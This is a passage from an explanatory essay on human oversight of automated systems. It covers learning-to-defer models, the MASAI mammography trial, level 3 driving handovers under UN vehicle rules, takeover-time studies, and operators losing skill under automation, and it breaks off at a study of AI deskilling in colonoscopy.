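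Being asked to decide may change how well people judge. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) points out that researchers had evaluated one such system on past decisions by people who didn't know they were part of a team with a machine. None of the earlier work it reviewed modelled how deferral affects a person's accuracy. A designer should therefore measure *h* with people working in the real arrangement, at a realistic pace.

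The rule can include the time test. Suppose a person answers too late 5 percent of the time and is wrong in 3 percent of the remaining cases. If a late answer does as much harm as a wrong one, the person's effective error rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03, or about 7.9 percent. The system should then defer to the person when its own chance of error is above 9.9 percent.

If there is also an automatic fallback, the person must do better than both the fallback and the model. Suppose each stop causes a loss of 4, in delay and inconvenience. Asking a person who is wrong 3 percent of the time causes an average loss of 5, so the system should stop without asking, however unsure the model is. If stopping causes a loss of 20, as it might on a fast road, the person is the better choice, provided they pass the time test.

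Different mistakes usually have different costs, so designers often have to replace *mC* and *hC* with sums over the possible mistakes. In the triage example, a 1 percent chance of sending a dangerously ill patient to the back of the queue may well justify a question, while a 20 percent chance of ranking a healthy patient too high may not. The threshold also depends on an accurate estimate of *m*, which has to come from the model or a monitor. An overconfident model would handle too many cases without referring them to a person.

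### Learning to defer

A developer can set this threshold on a finished model. In learning to defer, the developer instead trains the model and the deferral rule together, using cases labelled with both the right answer and the person's answer. Each training case has a loss of *C* if the model answers it wrongly. If the system defers, the loss is *c*, plus *C* if the person got it wrong. The developer looks for the model and rule with the lowest average loss.

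*Who Should Predict?* (2023) gives the example of a system that works with a radiologist to look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Training the model together with the rule that decides when to ask the radiologist lets the model concentrate on the cases the radiologist is more likely to get wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the X-rays are type A and half are type B, that the radiologist is right on 95 percent of A and 70 percent of B, and that the system can ask the radiologist without penalty.

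| | Model on type A | Model on type B | Model alone | Radiologist takes A, model takes B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | 85% | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| Trained with the deferral rule | 60% | 92% | 76% | 93.5% |

The second model performs worse alone but better with the radiologist. This is a serious drawback for a failsafe, because if the radiologist is ill or has a backlog, the hospital is left with a model that has barely learned to read type A. A developer who trains a model this way needs a fallback for when nobody responds, and should report the model's accuracy both alone and with the person.

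The training data are also expensive. *Who Should Predict?* notes that developers need both a person's answer and the true answer for every case. If the staff change, the old answers may not reflect how the new staff would answer.

Recent research has mostly focused on making the training mathematically sound. A training program cannot easily minimise a count of mistakes, because the count jumps when an answer changes from right to wrong. Researchers therefore use a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, and try to prove that minimising it leads to the best deferral rule. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) offers such guarantees for systems that can choose among several experts, who may be people or other models. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) includes a fee for each expert, like *c* above, and proves that as the surrogate loss approaches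 its minimum, the cost of the decisions approaches its own minimum.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) presents a method that separately estimates the probability of each answer and each expert's chance of being right. The deferral rule needs both estimates, and a designer could inspect them. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses systems that learn as they go and work with varying experts, which is closer to a hospital with changing shifts. Guarantees of this kind concern the mathematics of training, so they do not show that a tired radiologist in March will perform like the one whose answers the developer collected in January.

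*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) shows that when asking a person carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer whenever the person is more likely to be right than the model. It then raises the question of how a person could do better than a model that knew the true probability of each answer. The person would need information the model lacks, such as how the patient looks or what the previous scan showed. A designer should be able to name that information before adding a human backstop. If the person sees only the model's inputs, asking is justified only when the model is poorly trained or faces cases its training didn't prepare it for.

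### The MASAI mammography trial

A randomised trial in Swedish breast screening tested a related idea, using an AI risk score to allocate radiologists' attention. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial enrolled more than 100,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which is the standard procedure.

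In the other group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the program also supported the radiologists' own decisions. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of allocating readers from the effect of helping them read.

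The final results appeared in The Lancet in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last scheduled round. This rate should rise if an allocation rule sends dangerous cases to too few readers.

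| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that 105,934 women were randomised, so the interval cancer rates correspond to roughly 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the double-reading group. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not worse than double reading by more than a set margin, and it did. The 12 percent difference in favour of AI was not statistically significant,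 so it is not good evidence that AI-supported reading prevents interval cancers. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, reports a 16 percent lower rate of invasive interval cancers with AI.

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next round. Finding them early may have helped these women, since most were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, but some might never have caused harm.

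The trial is good evidence that the score can be used to choose which mammograms most need a second reading. It did not test letting the machine decide alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. There is good reason to keep that radiologist. In a study of past screenings, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that the trial's version of Transpara gave the highest score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had detected, but to only 45 percent of interval cancers, which radiologists had missed or which were not yet visible. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5 percent and left the second almost unchanged. More than half of the interval cancers would therefore have gone to a single reader.

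Mammogram reading also passes the time test easily. A radiologist can take an extra minute, or come back to an image the next day, without the cancer growing noticeably. The result is therefore weak evidence about people who have to decide in seconds.

### The dispute over standby drivers

Car makers disagree about whether a driver who may look away can serve as a backstop. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, dropped the idea in the 2010s after employees testing a motorway feature stopped paying attention to the road. It went on to build cars that need no driver. BMW and Mercedes-Benz instead sold level 3 systems, which let the driver look away but still depend on them as a backstop.

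BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* gave comfort and safety as the reasons for its system. A standby driver is also useful when the car can detect a limit of the system well in advance. If the motorway ends in 3 kilometres, a car at 60 km/h can give three minutes' notice. The driver then handles the city streets, and the maker can sell the feature long before its cars can drive themselves everywhere.

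With a sudden obstacle, by contrast, the time budget shrinks quickly as speed rises, under the same invented assumptions as before that the obstacle is seen at 250 metres and the vehicle brakes at 5 m/s².

| Speed | Time to reach the obstacle | Distance needed to stop | Time left before braking must begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 15.0 s | 28 m | 13.3 s |
| 95 km/h | 9.5 s | 70 m | 6.8 s |
| 130 km/h | 6.9 s | 130 m | 3.3 s |

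A driver with 10 seconds' notice could still brake in time at 60 km/h, but at 130 km/h the car has to deal with the obstacle alone. A faster level 3 car therefore has to handle more emergencies by itself, so its maker must solve many of the problems of a driverless car while still keeping a driver ready. Opponents of level 3 can fairly ask what the driver adds. The best answer is that the driver can continue the journey after the emergency, so the maker doesn't have to build a car that can always find a good place to stop.

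The level 3 systems on sale avoided much of this difficulty by limiting their speed. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, BMW's Personal Pilot L3, introduced in March 2024, cost €6,000 and worked only up to 60 km/h on motorways with physically separated lanes. Mercedes had introduced Drive Pilot in 2022 with a similar scope, and later raised the limit in Germany to 95 km/h. Dnistran reports in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Mercedes brought the system to the United States in late 2023.

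Mercedes and BMW both pulled back from level 3 driving in 2026. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class, which electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026) describes as a pause. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) then reported that BMW would drop its system when it updated the 7 Series in late April. BMW cited limited benefit to customers and weak demand. Its head of research and development, Joachim Post, said in March that level 3 was not yet profitable but that BMW would pursue it if a viable business emerged, according to S&P Global (2026). The carmaker Stellantis had already shelved its programme, AutoDrive, in 2025.

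None of these reasons is an admission that standby drivers are unsafe, but TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that money was not the only reason for the decision and that the handover problem was "managed rather than solved". The two explanations are compatible, because the low speed limit that gave drivers time to respond also made the feature useful mainly in traffic jams, which is limited value for €6,000.

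Mercedes is still pursuing both approaches. WardsAuto reports that the company is developing a level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h) and has begun testing a driverless level 4 system on public roads in Abu Dhabi. Waymo carries passengers without a driver in many US cities, though not currently on freeways. It still relies on remote staff, who have to pass the same two tests with a more limited view of the road.

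For now, buyers of the revised German saloons get advanced level 2 systems, which BMW calls Level 2+ and Mercedes calls Level 2++. The driver must supervise the car again, so it no longer has to call back someone who was reading. But the car doesn't promise a warning, so a driver whose attention has drifted will find it harder to intervene in time.

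## Design the handover

A standby driver may be reading or watching a film when the car reaches its limits, so a handover takes more than an alarm. The car has to check beforehand that somebody can respond, keep driving while it waits, detect when the person has taken over, and have a plan in case nobody does. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) has rules for each of these steps. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, where a barrier separates opposing traffic. The version that took effect in January 2023 allows speeds of up to 130 km/h.

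### A handover in time order

Suppose a driver is watching a film on the car's screen at 130 km/h when the car detects roadworks it cannot handle. The car has already been checking that the driver is available. It needs at least two separate signs from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the driver's own controls. If it has fewer, it must warn the driver immediately, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must send a takeover request. It also sends one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

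If the driver faints just after giving two signs, 30 seconds may pass before the warning, another 15 before the request, and at least 10 more before the car starts to stop by itself. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 2 km in those 55 seconds. It is still driving itself, so the delay does harm mainly if something else goes wrong too. The check is also easy to pass, because a person absorbed in a film blinks and moves as well. It is evidence that the driver is awake, but only weak evidence that they know what is on the road.

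For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the car must send the takeover request early enough to stop before it gets there if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres if it keeps driving for 10 seconds after the request, then another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s², so it must send the request at least 524 metres ahead. For roadworks, bad weather or a fault, it sends the request as soon as it detects the problem.

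| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both; stops the film on its own screen; keeps driving, perhaps more slowly |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning and adds vibration if it had none |
| 10 s at the earliest, if nobody has taken over | Starts a minimum risk manoeuvre with its hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s² |
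| About 19 s at the earliest, from 130 km/h | Comes to a standstill in the safest place it can reach |
| After the stop | Switches the system off and stays put until the driver moves it |

The car must normally wait 10 seconds for the driver to take over before it begins to stop, but the road ahead may not be clear for that long. A maker can get approval for a 130 km/h system whose sensors reach 150 metres, which the car covers in just over four seconds. As in the earlier braking example, the car itself has to deal with any obstacle that close. After a severe fault, it may begin to stop immediately.

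The driver can take over by steering firmly enough to override the system, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Holding the wheel alone is enough only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road ahead or in the mirrors. The driver can still take over in any of these ways during the minimum risk manoeuvre. If the driver never responds and the car stops, the system stays locked until somebody restarts the engine.

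Where the car stops depends on whether it can change lanes during the manoeuvre. A system approved for speeds above 60 km/h must have this ability, so it may be able to reach the hard shoulder. A slower system without it stops in its own lane, which is safer in a traffic jam than on a road where other traffic is moving.

### The rules adopted in June 2026

Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that writes vehicle rules adopted a wider framework that also covers driverless cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It has two documents because two separate treaties govern vehicle rules. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where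 manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Neither document applied everywhere from the day of the vote. Under a United Nations (2026) treaty notice dated 30 July, Regulation 185 takes effect in late January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months. UN News (2026) had expected it to take effect within roughly a month, but CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that the secretary of the working group told AFP the target was January. The global regulation has no common starting date for drivers or manufacturers. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country has to bring it into national law through its own process and may decide that it cannot.

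The new rules call a standby person a "fallback user". *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, says that a system that depends on a fallback user must verify that they are ready before it transfers control. If there is no fallback user, or the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state.

The change of name from "minimal" to "mitigated" risk is sensible, since a stopped car can still be in danger. In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE International wanted the guidance to be clear that both kinds of system must aim for a safe and legal stopping place when they leave their operating limits. It also found that the draft would require a manufacturer to report a vehicle that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place, and that the draft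 did not define an unsafe place. A robotaxi that stopped in the middle lane of a ring road could therefore count as a success. Regulators amended the fallback requirements again before the vote, which may or may not have closed this gap (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

Regulation 157 specifies how many seconds to wait. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new framework relies less on fixed pass-or-fail tests and more on the manufacturer's own safety case and on monitoring after sale. The manufacturer can therefore fit the handover to the system, but must defend its choice of time with evidence about people. A guidance document that should help with this is due for possible adoption in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026).

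### How long people take

The largest collection of such evidence is *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), in which Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies, most of them in driving simulators. The studies' mean takeover times averaged about 2.7 seconds and ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20.

Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included sound or vibration. They took longer if they were holding a device or doing something they had to look at. Age had no consistent effect. Studies with slower average takeovers also found more variation between drivers, so a designer who expects a slower handover also has to allow for more drivers taking much longer than average.

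Ten seconds may be too short for some drivers, even though the average takeover time was 2.7 seconds. Many of the experiments behind that average put an obstacle in front of the driver, and people hurry when they can see that they must. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people drive a simulator at 70 mph, and the car asked them to resume control when nothing was wrong on the road. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when drivers had only been watching and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. Individual times ran from about 2 seconds to nearly 26.

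If a car used the shortest times in Regulation 157, a driver who took 26 seconds to take over at 70 mph would have been stationary for about the last 8. The escalating warning would probably have made that driver respond sooner. Still, responding slowly to a calm request isn't a mistake, and a car that stops on the motorway because its driver finished reading a paragraph first has created a hazard where there was none. This is the best argument for giving long notice whenever the car can.

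In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (2022), Weaver and DeLucia reviewed 51 experiments, looking at how soon people acted and how well they drove. Drivers took over less well when they had been doing something else, especially something like reading that uses the same abilities as driving. The evidence that giving drivers less time harms their performance was weaker than one might expect. I would not take that as a reason to shorten the time, because drivers in a simulator know that a takeover is coming and that nobody can get hurt.

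Takeover time also ends too early to measure what a designer most needs to know, because a driver can turn the wheel before knowing what is in the next lane. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that simulator drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after resuming control before their steering settled. At 110 km/h, a car travels 1.2 km in 40 seconds. Unsteady steering need not cause a crash and hardly matters on an empty, straight road, but after a handover just before a junction, drivers are at their least steady where the driving is hardest.

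A test of a handover should therefore record at least how long the person takes to first act, to control the car as steadily as in ordinary driving, and to correctly describe the situation around them. A tester can measure the last by pausing the simulator and asking which lanes are occupied. The designer should also leave protection in place after the handover. Regulation 157 requires that switching off automated lane keeping does not switch off emergency braking or stability control.

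### Notice and warnings

If the end of the motorway is three minutes away, the car can notify the driver then and send the formal request to take over later. A driver who gets that notice can finish a message, put the phone down and look around before any time limit starts. The adopted UN text does not clearly define when a handover begins, so an early notice might count as the start. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed in September 2026 to state that an early notice does not start the handover, according to GlobalAutoRegs, an index of UN documents on vehicle rules. The change would remove a reason for manufacturers to wait until the last moment to alert drivers.

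Early notice works only for limits that the car can foresee. It also loses its value if it is often wrong, such as when a car warns of roadworks that ended last week, because drivers would learn to wait for the actual request to take over.

The case for combining signals in the request to take over is fairly strong. Zhang and colleagues found slower responses to requests that used only a visual signal, which makes sense because a driver looking at a phone does not see the dashboard. Sound reaches people wherever they look, but a deaf driver or one with loud headphones may miss it. A vibrating seat reaches both, but vibration cannot convey an explanation. The Scottish Law Commission, in its work with the Law Commission of England and Wales on self-driving cars, also called for a clear signal to several senses and enough time for the person to become aware of the situation.

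Adding more signals helps only up to a point. On Flight 447, one alarm sounded for most of the time when the pilots needed to notice another. Regulation 157 allows takeover warnings to take priority over the car's other warnings, and designers should use that freedom to silence any that can wait, such as a low-washer-fluid chime.

The car can stop a film on its own screen but not on the phone in the driver's hand, which falls outside the regulation. This gap matters because holding a device is one of the things that slow people down in a handover. A maker could link the phone to the car so that the car can pause it, or base the notice period on tests with drivers who are holding a phone. The September proposals would add the suspension of other activities to the 2026 rules, but only activities that the vehicle provides or enables.

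The Air France and Boeing accidents also suggest that a handover request should include what is wrong and what the system is still doing. Regulation 157 requires the car only to show a picture of hands and a steering wheel, with optional explanatory text, and to indicate a fault. A better message for the roadworks might be "Lane closed in 400 m. Car still steering. Take the wheel."

Experiments support this idea less than the accidents do. Weaver and DeLucia found that the kinds of extra information researchers had tried made no difference to takeover performance. Drivers with only a few seconds to act may not read it, or the displays may have been poor. Either way, a designer should keep the message to a few words and should not shorten the notice period because the message is there. The same information probably helps more when the person has time to use it.

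### Transferring control

A system can let go all at once or reduce its effort as the person takes over. The danger of letting go at once is greatest in a bend. Take a car, with invented numbers, that is doing 100 km/h round a bend with a radius of 600 metres, with 0.95 metres between its side and the lane marking. If the steering goes slack and the car continues straight, then after *t* seconds it has drifted outwards by roughly

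(*vt*)² / 2*R*

where *v* is its speed in metres per second and *R* the radius of the bend. After one second the drift is 0.64 metres, and after 1.2 seconds the car crosses the line. A driver whose hands were resting on the wheel has barely begun to feel that it needs turning.

The September proposals would require the system to keep safe control until the handover is complete and to reduce its steering gradually as the user takes over. They would also let the system increase its steering again if the vehicle responds unsafely. Regulation 157 already allows a similar fade-out of corrective steering after the switch-off.

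Gradual transfer has its own risk, because for a few seconds the person and the system are both steering. The driver cannot easily tell how much of the car's response is their own doing, and a system that increases its effort again can feel as if it is fighting the driver. The 737 MAX pilots repeatedly experienced this. So the shared period should be short, the system should add effort only to prevent a specific danger, and the display should show the car as still in control until the system has fully let go. A slow fade has little benefit on a straight road when the driver is already steering steadily.

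It should be clear at every moment who is driving. Regulation 157 requires an active system to show a steering wheel or vehicle symbol marked "A" or "AUTO", or a standard symbol, and a second indication that the driver can see from the corner of the eye, such as a light on the wheel rim. The second indication has to change when the car sends a takeover request.

The sign that the system is off is weaker. The symbol disappears and a sound plays, but the car may omit the sound if the takeover request already had one. After a normal handover, the driver may therefore have to infer that they are in charge from a light that has gone out and an alarm that has stopped. People are poor at noticing what is missing. A display that changes to "You are driving" would cost almost nothing to add, and it would make clear who is in control, as "I have the controls" is supposed to do between two pilots.

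When automated lane keeping switches off, Regulation 157 does not allow it to drop into a lesser assistance feature that continues to steer or control speed. This prevents a common confusion, because a driver who felt the wheel still moving could easily believe that the car was still responsible. The UN rule on driver assistance, as published by EUR-Lex, states explicitly that such features only assist and that the driver always remains responsible for control.

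### Accidental handovers and refusals

An unprepared person should not end up in control by accident, for example because a knee bumps the wheel or a child reaches for a button. Regulation 157 therefore requires the off-switch to be protected, such as by a double press or two buttons at once, and the system to check that the driver is holding the steering wheel. To override the system, a turn of the wheel has to exceed a set force and duration, and the threshold depends on whether the driver appears attentive. If someone presses a pedal or uses the indicator without completing a takeover, the car issues a takeover request, because the input may mean they want control.

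A designer can set these thresholds too high as well as too low. A driver who sees a lorry that the sensors have missed needs to steer at once and should not have to remember a double press. Lowering the threshold for a driver who is looking at the road is a good compromise, as long as the car can detect where they are looking.

Sometimes the system should refuse to hand over. Regulation 157 lets the car delay the switch-off during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger of collision has passed, and reduce or suppress a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision. The question is harder in a car that can finish its trip alone, where a passenger who has been drinking may ask to drive the last few kilometres home. The adopted wording could be misread as obliging such a car to comply with any request, so one of the September proposals would make clear that it may begin the handover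 only if it can assess the person as available to drive.

The same countries want to require the system to stop the handover and bring the car to a mitigated risk condition if the user is not "suitably engaged" when the time runs out. If the user had started the handover, the system could instead carry on as before. In both cases, it would have to tell the user promptly that it had stopped the handover and why.

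The definition of "suitably engaged" is still in dispute. Instead of requiring the person to touch the steering wheel, the proposals would require them to be physically positioned to operate the controls, and would accept a gaze that moves between several relevant areas. They would also require the person to have already responded appropriately to the transfer. This last test seems the most useful of the three, because someone can hold the wheel and face the windscreen while thinking about something else, but a correct response to the road is much harder to produce by accident.

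Refusing to hand over control is in tension with the lesson of the 737 MAX, where the automation should have given way to the pilots. The two can be reconciled if the system refuses only when it can still drive or stop safely itself and has good evidence that the person cannot take control safely. If the system can no longer drive or stop safely, a driver of doubtful fitness may be the best option left. For example, a car whose steering motor has failed should not refuse to hand over because the driver may be drunk.

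GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* describes draft guidance under which a system with a fallback user may respond to a police officer's signals by transferring control to that user. This makes sense if the officer is directing cars slowly past an accident. If the officer has just stepped into the road, the user has no time to take over, so the car has to stop for the officer first.

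### Back to the machine

Returning control to the system looks easier because the person is alert and chooses the moment. Regulation 157 requires automated lane keeping to be off by default each time the engine starts. The driver can activate it only by a deliberate action, and only if the driver is belted in and available, the road and weather are suitable, the data recorder works, and the system has passed its self-check. If the car does not allow activation, it must at least display that the system is unavailable.

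The worst error here is for the driver to let go when the automation hasn't taken over. This can happen if the driver presses the button, hears a click and looks down at a book while the car is still checking the conditions. In Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, drivers took between about 3 and 24 seconds to give control back to the automation when asked to, so an invitation to switch on doesn't show that the switch has happened. In a safe handover, the driver asks for the automation and keeps driving until the system has checked the conditions and confirmed with a positive signal that it has taken over.

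The same design locks the driver out of the system after a minimum risk manoeuvre until they restart the engine. A driver who failed to respond once may be ill or asleep, and if they could switch the system straight back on, the same thing could happen a few kilometres later. The restart is a crude test of fitness to drive, but it does require a deliberate act.

### The same sequence at a bedside

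An intensive care pump might give a drug to raise blood pressure and adjust the dose automatically using a sensor in the patient's artery. This device and its numbers are invented, and clinicians would have to set the real ones. If the sensor signal fails, the pump can no longer calculate the dose the patient needs, but stopping abruptly could kill the patient. Like the car, it must therefore keep working during the handover, which it does by holding the last dose that kept the pressure in range.

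Before any failure, the system should record which nurse is responsible and whether that nurse is nearby, for instance from a badge reader at the bed. When a failure occurs, an alarm sounds at the bedside and the nurse's pager vibrates and displays a message: "Pressure signal lost. Dose held at 6 ml/h since 14:02." After 60 seconds without a response, the system alerts the nurse in charge. If nobody has taken over after three minutes, it calls the emergency team and continues to hold the dose, because in this case the pump has no safe way to stop.

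Silencing the alarm must not count as taking over, because a nurse may silence it to hear a colleague or on the way to another patient. To take control, the nurse should have to check the blood pressure with a cuff and then confirm the current dose or set a new one. The display should then change from "AUTOMATIC, HOLDING" to "MANUAL" with the nurse's name, so that if two nurses answer the alarm, they can see which of them is controlling the pump.

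Operators in a chemical plant or power station face a problem similar to the steering problem from the bend. If a controller has a valve 70 percent open and the manual setting is still at 20 percent from last week, switching to manual slams the valve most of the way shut. Control engineers avoid this with bumpless transfer, in which the manual setting follows the automatic one, so the valve stays where it is until the operator moves it. The pump should have the same feature in both directions. When the sensor works again, automatic control should resume only after the nurse has checked the new readings and switched it back on, and it should start from the dose the nurse has chosen.

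## Keep the person able to take over

Even a well-designed handover needs a person who is paying attention and knows what to do. The longer a system works without trouble, the harder it is to keep that person ready. They watch less closely, lose track of what the system is doing and get out of practice, perhaps without anyone noticing until the system fails.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this happens. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, but her argument applies to any system with a human backstop.

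Designers who see the operator as unreliable and want to automate the job can automate only the parts they know how to specify. The operator keeps the rest, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new output level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has spent years only monitoring the plant may therefore perform like a beginner when taking over. The plant is probably in an unusual state by then, which demands more skill than usual. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

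Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can replace the constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a computer makes decisions faster and from more information than a person can, the operator cannot check them all as they happen.

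Bainbridge concluded that the first operators of an automated plant may cope well because they used to run it by hand, but their successors will never have had that practice. She also concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least experience with problems.

Strauch (2017), in his own *Ironies of Automation*, judged these problems still unresolved despite decades of research and accident investigations. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, criticize the engineers who try to solve them. They argue that the field treats variation in how people work as a defect to remove through training, procedures and more automation, although systems depend on that variation whenever conditions differ from those they were designed for. They describe an imaginary worker who mostly obeys the rules but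 becomes creative when necessary.

Their paper is an argument without new measurements, but it identifies a real weakness in many backstop roles. Bainbridge had made a similar point when she called it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. If a company allows its staff only to follow a script, they will have little to draw on in situations the script doesn't cover.

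### How the ability is lost

Several different things can go wrong, and they call for different remedies.

| Problem | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Falling vigilance | The person is looking at the display but misses a rare event or responds late |
| Over-trust | After a long run without failures, the person checks less often and starts doing other things |
| Loss of situation awareness | The person cannot say what the system is doing or what will happen next |
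| Automation bias | The person accepts a wrong output despite contrary evidence, or does nothing because no alarm has sounded |
| Loss of skill | The person is alert but acts slowly or clumsily, or cannot work out what is wrong |

Inattention and loss of skill need different remedies. A break can restore vigilance but not a skill that has faded over months, and a refresher course won't help someone who is looking at a phone.

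Over-trust is hard to prevent because the person's experience supports it. If a car's system fails on one trip in 10,000, someone who drives to work and back every day of the year will go nearly 14 years between failures, on average. Because supervisors may relax as failures become rarer, improving a system can add less safety than its designers expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system fails once in 100 hours and its supervisor misses one failure in 20. An uncaught failure then happens once in 2,000 hours. A better version fails once in 1,000 hours, but its supervisor misses two failures in five, so an uncaught failure happens once in 2,500 hours. Making the system ten times as reliable has reduced uncaught failures by only a fifth.

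A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments to test whether this trade-off is real. Each experiment compared different degrees of automation, from systems that only gather or analyse information to systems that also choose an action and carry it out. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated a correlation, where +1 means that performance always rose with the degree of automation and −1 means that it always fell.

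Performance tended to improve with more automation while the automation worked (average correlation +0.51), but to get worse when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29). Of the nine experiments that measured performance after a breakdown, five found that more automation made it worse, three found practically no relation, and one suggested the opposite.

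The damage seemed greatest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. Only two of the experiments that crossed this boundary measured performance after a breakdown. The correlation with that performance was −0.90, but two experiments are too few to give designers a firm finding.

Most of the 18 experiments also used students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in a complex workplace. The meta-analysis is better evidence that the trade-off exists than of how large it would be in a control room.

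### What pilots forget

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examines which skills fade. The researchers put 16 working airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took away different parts of the automation.

The pilots were a little rusty but could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well. Only two said they practised with all the flying aids off at least sometimes. They had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abort the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

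The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made all the airspeed readings wrong, much as ice had done on Flight 447. Every pilot said that something was wrong, but 15 of the 16 still followed the false reading until the stall warning went off, and eight of them set it off between 4 and 13 times.

About every two minutes during the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7 percent when they flew without aids. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. This fits the idea that people keep their skills by following what the automation does, but the study had only 16 pilots, and the weaker ones may simply have been more prone to daydreaming. The researchers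 also had no earlier scores to show how much skill each pilot had lost.

Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' handling skills had lasted well, but their memory for procedures and similar mental skills had declined significantly. Training for takeovers should therefore spend more time on diagnosis than on steering, at least for people who once learned to steer well.

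### Skill loss among doctors who use AI

The clearest warning about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. The main measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

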